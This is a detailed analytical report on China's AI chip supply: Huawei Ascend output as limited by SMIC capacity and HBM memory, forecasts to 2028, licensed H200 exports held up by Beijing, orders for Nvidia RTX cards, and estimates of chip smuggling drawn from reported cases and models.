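| Processor dies | SMIC, and factories Huawei is building | Bar Huawei from using TSMC and keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, out of China |
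| Die yield | The same | Leave SMIC with older machines that need extra steps to print small features |
| HBM | CXMT and the smaller XMC | Bar foreign companies from selling advanced HBM to China and restrict some tools for making it |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian | Restrict few of the tools |

The equipment controls have gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, points out that China could still buy an older Dutch lithography machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips. It also finds that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment.

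### Dies and yield

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC had capacity for about 45,000 wafers a month of chips at 7 nanometres or better at the end of 2025, and expected this to rise to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. As few as 20,000 wafers a month could supply several million AI chips a year, according to *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* in Tom's Hardware.

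The number of working dies on each wafer depends heavily on their size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an illustration. If 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work, and each covers 137 square millimetres, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Applying that density to Huawei's AI chips gives:

| | 910C die | 950 die |
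|---|---|---|
| Area (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

The 950's die is smaller than the 910C's, so Huawei gets more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. Both chips use two dies, and although the 950 is slower, a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice as much compute.

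The 70 percent yield for SMIC is assumed, not measured, but the result leaves a wide margin for error. At the assumed yields, the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would take about 9,000 wafers a month, or a seventh of SMIC's advanced capacity. If the true yields were half as high, the chips would still take less than a third of that capacity.

Using all 60,000 wafers for 910Cs would produce about 5 million of them, roughly what Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make in 2026 with unlimited memory. But SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, and its factories are nearly full. To make that many 910Cs, Huawei would have to displace some of SMIC's other customers or rely on its own new factories.

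Huawei's past output is weak evidence of SMIC's capacity, however, because so many of the dies came from TSMC. Huawei violated export controls by using a front company to buy roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers, which held more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were dual-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. Even if packaging plants ruined one die in five, the TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years.

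SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some of the TSMC dies were left at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected these to run out by mid-2026, so the second half of 2026 should show for the first time whether SMIC can supply Huawei alone.

### Memory is the tighter limit

By September 2025, Patel and colleagues had concluded that memory was replacing dies as the main limit on Huawei's production. They noted that Chinese officials in trade talks had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. The officials may have asked only for what they thought they could get, but their request is consistent with the estimates of SMIC's capacity.

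Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. The US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. In all, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks from this stockpile left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Making about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs would have used 7.6 million of them, including a fifth lost in packaging. With similar losses, the remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese and smuggled memory.

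CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to make HBM. Its project to make HBM3, the generation the H100 uses, slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of the faster HBM3E.

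Two months later, only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at the market leader, SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, adds that CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, which *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes to China's memory shortage. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get nearly three times as much usable memory from the same number of wafers.

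Prices also suggest that memory is the limit. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a card with the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) put the price increase at 20 to 50 percent in two months. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that the price of a unit of smuggled HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 at that price.

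Reports conflict on who makes Huawei's newest memory. Analysts quoted in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) describe it as Huawei's own breakthrough. Stan relays a report that Huawei told customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that it asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Both could be partly true, since Huawei may design its own stacks but have no Chinese factory that can make enough of them. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier.

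### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's output by matching each type of chip to a source of memory. The last column converts the chips to H100e at their rated speeds, about 0.51 for each 950 and 0.81 for each 910C:

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 348,000 |
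| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 888,000 |

The total is within 1 percent of Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100e. It includes more 910Cs than the 280,000 that the leftover stockpile could supply. This is because Huawei probably used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 production, which saved part of the stockpile. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products.

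Chips with foreign HBM make up about a third of the total but provide 44 percent of the compute. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which have half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Chips with Chinese HBM provide 14 percent of the compute.

Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100e, so the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip to 0.59. Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips, and the two differences multiply:

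(5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million) × (3.9 ÷ 0.59) = 3.9 × 6.6 = about 26

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals, Huawei would produce at most 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

Evidence from the end of the year suggests that 1.5 million chips is somewhat too high for Huawei's 2026 output. The analysts quoted by CFi.CN agree that Huawei aims to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, but they expect it to supply the 950DT in volume only from the end of 2026 or early 2027, because it lacks production capacity, not orders. If all 320,000 950DTs arrived in 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be 1.18 million chips, or about 730,000 H100e.

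### Why other estimates are lower

SemiAnalysis forecast that China would make the equivalent of 62,000 B300s in 2026, the lower of the two forecasts that the Institute for Progress used. At the institute's conversion rate, that is about 235,000 H100e, barely a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The forecast is this low because SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e.

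Epoch AI is less optimistic than Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM: its 240,000 950DTs contain fewer than 1 million stacks. Its total is higher because it includes chips that Patel and colleagues left out, since they expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, assumed no smuggling, and thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has since built half of its production around slower memory. Whether the 950PRs should count in full depends on the work they are used for, because they add a lot of arithmetic speed but much less capacity for generating text.

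Erich Grunewald also treated HBM as the limit on the number of Ascends. He expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with Chinese-made Ascends supplying about a quarter of them, or 80,000 (roughly 300,000 H100e). This is unsurprisingly close to SemiAnalysis's forecast, since both start from a shortage of HBM.

Estimates based only on SMIC's capacity are much higher than those that account for memory supply. Patel and colleagues estimate that China could make 300,000 chips with the memory it is expected to have, and more than 5 million if memory were not a limit. SMIC could probably make enough dies for the Council on Foreign Relations' high case of 4 million Huawei chips in 2027. But at four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip, Huawei would need 16 million stacks, more than the entire stockpile of foreign HBM.

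### The forecast to 2028

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, plus all the HBM from XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT.

With only this memory, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Measured by memory bandwidth, its share would be 3.2 percent. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia would still make more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei.

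Smuggling could not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. The recent black-market price is far higher, at $4,000 for an HBM3E stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, or $111 to $167 per gigabyte. At that price, the same memory would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion.

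Huawei would also struggle to get enough processor dies to use all that memory. SMIC will make the Ascend 960, Huawei's main chip for 2028, with the same process as the 950, so making it twice as fast as the 950 probably takes about twice as much silicon. At the yields calculated earlier, making 11 million of these chips would take more than 70,000 wafers a month, nearly all the advanced capacity SMIC was expected to have in 2027.

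Chinese HBM production should nevertheless grow quickly, and by 2028 weaker chips will account for almost as much of Huawei's disadvantage as scarce memory. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
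| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

The supply of memory will still determine how many chips Huawei can make in 2028, but each gigabyte will give Huawei only a ninth of the compute it would give Nvidia. The Ascend 960 should have 288 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes and perform more than nine times as many 4-bit operations per second as the Ascend 960. Nvidia has not settled how much memory to use, and early reports put the figure at one terabyte. That would reduce Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte and the number of chips it could make from its supply of memory.

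The controls on lithography explain much of the difference in speed. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only 20 percent denser than its current best, but Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both use more wafers, and losing a larger package to one failed part costs more. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

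### Other Chinese chipmakers

China's smaller chipmakers face the same memory shortage as Huawei and should add only about 250,000 H100e in 2026. According to China Economic Review, Cambricon has raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have made similar increases. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its supply of chips tightened.

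Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. As long as HBM supply limits chip production, most of the stacks they obtain will be ones Huawei would otherwise have used. In Epoch AI's forecast, companies other than Huawei get 35 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If their chips provided as much compute per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, that share would be enough for nearly 500,000 H100e and would bring the Chinese total to about 1.5 million.

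### What balance in 2028 would require

Bernstein forecasts that China's supply of AI chips will match demand in 2028. At the 910C's price of $10,000, that implies Chinese chips equivalent to about 7 million H100s, nearly five times the 1.5 million that Chinese HBM would support in Epoch AI's forecast.

Turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months, so the memory for 2028's chips has to enter production between August 2027 and July 2028. If CXMT's capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures, it will devote an average of about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM in that period. It would need nearly 300,000 for balance, assuming that XMC's output grew in proportion. That is about as much as CXMT's total capacity for all types of memory in 2026, which DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, projected at 290,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. Better yields could reduce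 the number of wafers needed, but Epoch AI already assumes that yields will improve by 2028.

CXMT would need to make less HBM if Huawei kept selling many chips without it. If such chips supplied 43 percent of the compute, as expected in 2026, about 170,000 wafers a month would be enough. That is still almost three times the forecast, and buyers would have many chips that are poor at generating text.

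*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic. It agrees that HBM limits Chinese output but expects CXMT to make HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, by 2028. It cites a 20-fold rise in CXMT's quarterly revenue between early 2023 and late 2025, but most of that revenue came from ordinary memory. CXMT could also succeed in making HBM4 without making enough of it. In May, Futurum thought CXMT was already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, but in October CXMT was still struggling with its yields.

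Supply and demand could more plausibly balance a few years later. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei alone could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China ends that year with memory capacity of 2 million wafers a month and uses 30 percent of it for HBM. This would be well above the 7 million implied for 2028, although demand would presumably have grown too.

Chinese companies' sales could also reach Bernstein's forecast of $91 billion without the extra memory. At the 950DT's September price, that money would buy only 2.4 million cards, or about 1.2 million H100e, and CXMT could supply the memory for them with roughly the HBM capacity that SemiAnalysis expects. Buyers would get about a sixth of the compute that the same money would have bought at the 910C's earlier price.

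## How many chips export licences have let in

Chinese factories cannot make enough chips for the country's developers, so the shortfall also depends on how many chips the US government lets Nvidia sell to China and how many the Chinese government lets in. Nearly all the American AI chips that Chinese companies have legally bought needed no export licence. Some arrived before the controls began in October 2022, and Nvidia designed most of the others to stay just within the limits. The main exception is the H200, which Nvidia can sell to China only under licence, and about 40,000 of these have reached the mainland.

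### The limits and the chips made to fit them

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips with both a total processing performance (TPP, speed multiplied by number of bits) of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connection speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule therefore covered the A100 as well as the much faster H100, which has never been legally available in China.

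Nvidia responded by slowing the connections to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the arithmetic speed, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that, according to former officials, the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the limits did not change until October 2023. The H800 was on the market for only about seven months of that time, according to the Institute for Progress. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates H800 sales at about 7,400 in the first quarter of 2023, so Chinese buyers must have received more than 90 percent of their H800s after March.

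In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Slower data-centre chips also needed one if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres, was too high. The density had to be below 1.6 for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and below 3.2 for those between 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. Because the rule no longer limited connections, Nvidia could raise the speed of the H20's to 900 gigabytes per second. The rule did not limit memory either, so the H20 could be very good at running models.

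The government closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed. In January 2026 it loosened the controls, and BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips. The H200's TPP is over six times the H20's. The Institute for Progress points out that it is also almost ten times the control threshold, apparently meaning the lowest limit in the 2023 rule.

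The table shows how many chips each rule let through. ChinaTalk took the figures for the first four chips from Epoch AI's data, and Grunewald estimated the number of H200s.

| Chip | On legal sale in China | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 4,992 | 600 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,992 | 400 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
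| H800 | 2023, until October | 15,832 | 400 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | About February 2024 to April 2025 | 2,368 | 900 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| H200 | Since January 2026, under licence | 15,832 | 900 | about 40,000 | about 40,000 |

Including AMD's small contribution, legal imports come to roughly 500,000 H100e. The H800 supplied almost a quarter of this, although Nvidia sold fewer H800s than any other chip in the table except the H200. The 2022 rule therefore let in a lot of computing power for the time it was in force, because a chip could match an H100's arithmetic speed and still be legal.

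Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these figures. Allen notes that the company reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023. At the prices in Epoch AI's data, $12,000 for an A800 and $25,000 for an H100, the A800s and H800s in the table would have cost about $4.4 billion. Gaming cards and networking equipment could account for the rest, but Nvidia may also have sold more H800s than the table shows. The H20 figure looks more reliable. If the 1.5 million H20s were sold at a steady rate while the chip was on sale, about 1.2 million were sold in 2024. Epoch AI cites estimates that China legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips that year.

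When Nvidia could sell its China-specific chips, they made up around 15 percent of its sales, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that after H20 exports stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least by rated speed.

### Permission without delivery

The January 2026 rule caps exports of a chip to China at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 percent US tariff.

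*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, used past sales to estimate that the volume cap would allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, put the number at 900,000. The Institute for Progress added that a million H200s would provide about four times as much compute as China could make for itself in 2026, but this relied on low forecasts of Huawei's production. With Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei, and with the smaller Chinese chipmakers included, a million H200s would provide slightly less compute than Chinese factories do.

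Washington approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The approvals could therefore cover about a million chips, the top of the Institute for Progress's range.

Very few chips arrived under the licences. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

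| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | more than 2 million |
| US volume cap, as estimated by the Institute for Progress | 787,000 to 1 million |
| Chips Nvidia had in stock by March, if it had sold none | about 950,000 |
| Reported total that Beijing might approve | fewer than 200,000 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Chips in mainland China by November | about 40,000 |

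### What held the H200s back

Beijing's limit is the lowest in the table, so a higher American cap would have brought no more H200s into mainland China unless Beijing also raised its own. If Beijing had admitted the chips in Hong Kong, Chinese developers would have gained about 600,000 H100e, more than all legal imports since 2020 combined. Those chips had presumably already met the American conditions, because exports to Hong Kong need the same licences.

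Beijing had previously banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, a weakened graphics card. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to keep buying large numbers of better chips such as the H200, because China had no competing product and had not restricted them. The Institute for Security and Technology was more cautious, warning in February that Beijing would keep considerable leverage by choosing which imports to approve.

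In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. This division suits Huawei's chips, which are harder to use for training. However, most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

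The refusal has been expensive for buyers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $890,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies had ordered licensed H200s at about $27,000 each, or $216,000 for eight. The server's other components account for only a small part of the difference.

If Beijing lifted its restrictions, the American conditions would become the main limit, because Chinese companies had ordered at least twice as many H200s as the cap would allow. The promise not to divert chips from American customers could reduce exports further. The Institute for Progress found little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would break this promise, since few customers were still buying new H200s. But making more H200s could break it, because they use the same type of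 high-bandwidth memory as the Blackwell B200. Each H200 uses six stacks and each B200 uses eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s instead. A strict reading of the rule might therefore have limited exports to the 700,000 or so chips that Nvidia had in stock when the policy changed.

Nvidia's supply was not the reason so few H200s arrived. The company made about 250,000 more in early 2026. It stopped in March to wait for Beijing's approval and used the factory capacity for its next generation of chips. Later that month, Jensen Huang said H200 production would restart.

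On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had little reason to send more while 600,000 were already waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia may also have become more cautious about export controls, as BIS had announced its rule on data centres abroad the day before, and Nvidia's board has since created a committee to oversee compliance. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November but think his return is unlikely to help Chinese buyers.

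The sales figures are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, more than twice Grunewald's estimate of how many reached the mainland. Some of them are probably in Hong Kong. But the stockpile of 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion, and in July Kessler had described shipments to Hong Kong and the mainland as trivial. Either the 600,000 figure is too high, or Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stockpile.

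### A forecast that went wrong

Early in 2026, Grunewald expected licensed H200s to provide about 60 percent of the 320,000 B300-equivalents he thought China would acquire that year. That would have been about 192,000 B300-equivalents, or 730,000 H100e.

Grunewald later estimated that only about 40,000 arrived, a little over 5 percent of that number. Chinese factories should add about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, so H200s make up about 3 percent of new compute, or less if smuggled chips are included. The H200s in Hong Kong and on the mainland total about 640,000, so Grunewald was nearly right about how many Washington and Nvidia would make available, but he overestimated how many Beijing would let in.

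He also underestimated Huawei's output by nearly as much, so the two errors almost cancelled. His total was about 1.2 million H100e, close to what Chinese factories and imported H200s together should provide. China has therefore gained about as much compute as he expected, but much less of it is well suited to training.

### Cards that need no licence

Chinese companies have also been buying Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, which can legally be exported without a licence if they are slow enough. They bought more than a million in a year, according to the Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*.

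ChinaTalk's count of legal imports leaves out these cards, although they may add substantial compute. The 2023 rule allows a TPP of just under 4,800 for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which is about 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.3 H100e. A million cards at that limit would provide 300,000 H100e, more than all of China's H20s. The real figure is probably lower because many cards will be slower. Workstation cards also lack the fast connections of data-centre chips, so they are much better suited to running models than to training large ones.

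Chinese orders for the newest of these cards, the RTX PRO 5500, far exceed what Nvidia plans to make. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, and that orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. Nvidia might make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027, according to the same report, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

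Reuters' sources said Nvidia can fill 5 to 10 percent of these orders, while Bloomberg's said it can fill about 1 percent of orders worth $70 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Both estimates probably refer to the same orders, since 6 million cards at $11,400 each would cost $68 billion. The 1 percent, or tens of thousands of cards, covers only the next few months, and commercial shipments do not begin until early 2027. If Nvidia eventually fills 5 to 10 percent, Chinese buyers will get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, equivalent to at most 180,000 H100s.

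In this case, the immediate limit is Nvidia's production. Nvidia is expected to give much of its capacity at TSMC to its more advanced Rubin chips (Kwon, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*). Nvidia blamed "outdated" export controls (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Both explanations can be true, because Chinese companies would have less use for workstation cards if they could buy Nvidia's best data-centre chips. Beijing could also block the RTX PRO 5500, as it did the similar RTX 6000D.

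### Whether unfilled orders measure need

If Chinese companies needed all 6 million cards they ordered and Nvidia supplied a tenth of them, they would be short of 5.4 million cards, or up to 1.6 million H100e. But a buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs, a practice supply-chain researchers call shortage gaming. If every buyer did this, the real need would be only 600,000 cards, and Nvidia could meet it in full while leaving orders for 5.4 million cards unfilled. It would help to know whether companies ordered before or after learning how few cards Nvidia could supply.

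Some orders may also be duplicate or speculative. Nvidia sells through partners, so a developer that asks two of them for the same cards could be counted twice. Other buyers may hope to resell cards or rent them out at a profit.

The total value of the orders suggests that they are inflated. In December 2025, Bernstein forecast that Chinese demand for all AI chips would be $69 billion in 2027, about the same as the orders for this one card. Its newer investment forecast implies about $80 billion, if chips keep their 2025 share of spending. Chinese companies are unlikely to spend nearly their whole chip budget on workstation cards when they also want Huawei's chips and H200s. The H200 orders seem inflated too. Two million at $27,000 each would cost $54 billion, more than the $50 billion that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to spend on all AI chips in 2026.

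Adding the H200 and RTX orders together could count the same demand twice. A company that wanted H200s to run its models in January may have ordered RTX cards for the same purpose in October, after Beijing withheld the H200s.

Still, there is good evidence that much of the demand is real. Companies have already paid for a million gaming and workstation cards. According to Kwon, Chinese buyers avoided the RTX 6000D in 2025 because they thought it was too expensive for its performance, but its price in China has since doubled. Kwon also describes a Shenzhen-listed company that disclosed a contract for 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s and warned investors that some might arrive late or not at all.

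If the RTX PRO 5500 performs at the legal limit, it costs about $38,000 per H100e, compared with about $73,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT at its September price. The Ascend's faster memory makes up for some of the difference when it runs models. A company that cannot get H200s could still have a sound reason to buy the Nvidia card in large numbers.

The orders are best treated as an upper limit on demand for the RTX PRO 5500 at its current price. Deposits and cancellation terms would show how firmly buyers are committed. There would be even better evidence if Beijing admitted the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because the number of RTX orders companies then cancelled would show how much the apparent demand for the two chips overlaps.

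## How many chips are smuggled into China

Smugglers have probably brought far more computing power into China than the roughly 40,000 H200s that have arrived under licence. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips had added the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That could be more than twice the true number or less than half of it, because nobody records smuggled chips and analysts have to infer the total from advertisements, criminal charges, trade statistics and other traces.

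The estimates leave out smuggled memory and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

The estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on a model that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024.

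In the main route they modelled, shell companies in other Asian countries buy small batches of chips from resellers, relabel them as something else and send them to China, where dealers sell them. The calculation for this route is:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that about 70 sellers in China were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips. Some might have been fakes or duplicates, and others might not have advertised, so Grunewald and Fist assumed a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that the average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, measured by ratio, is about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives:

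75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips

They also modelled a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order chips in bulk and send many of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent. They thought there was a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both routes in 2024. Their combined median estimate was about 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI gives the 90 percent interval as 17,000 to 772,000.

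The weakest input is the number of chips per seller. Grunewald and Fist calculated from news reports that the average seller moved about 200 chips a year, or 15,000 for 75 sellers. They used a much higher central figure because a few large deals can dominate the total, and reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, but it makes the median depend mostly on deals that nobody has reported. In 2023, before most of the reporting, the same two researchers' median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 chips, even if smugglers made a concerted effort.

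A rough check of three Chinese websites found 57 listings for servers containing restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. If the other listings were similar, the total stock was about 98,000 chips. However, sellers can exaggerate their stock or list the same chips twice. Even if the total is accurate, it covers only what was for sale at one time, and annual sales could be several times higher or lower.

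### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling in April 2026 and combined them. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

The larger case involves the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They say he and others diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be only about 16,000 chips. But they also say most of the servers the front company ordered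 went to China.

The front company was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. According to Grunewald, the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. So OBON probably could not have installed them all in Thailand. This supports the claim that many went elsewhere, but it does not show how many reached China. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

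The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents chips to Chinese customers, which is generally legal. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected its sites in late 2025, it found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for, or 111,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. The count is disputed, and two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

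Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one". Grunewald notes that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia sold the chips it counted, so an independent count by serial number could settle most of the dispute.

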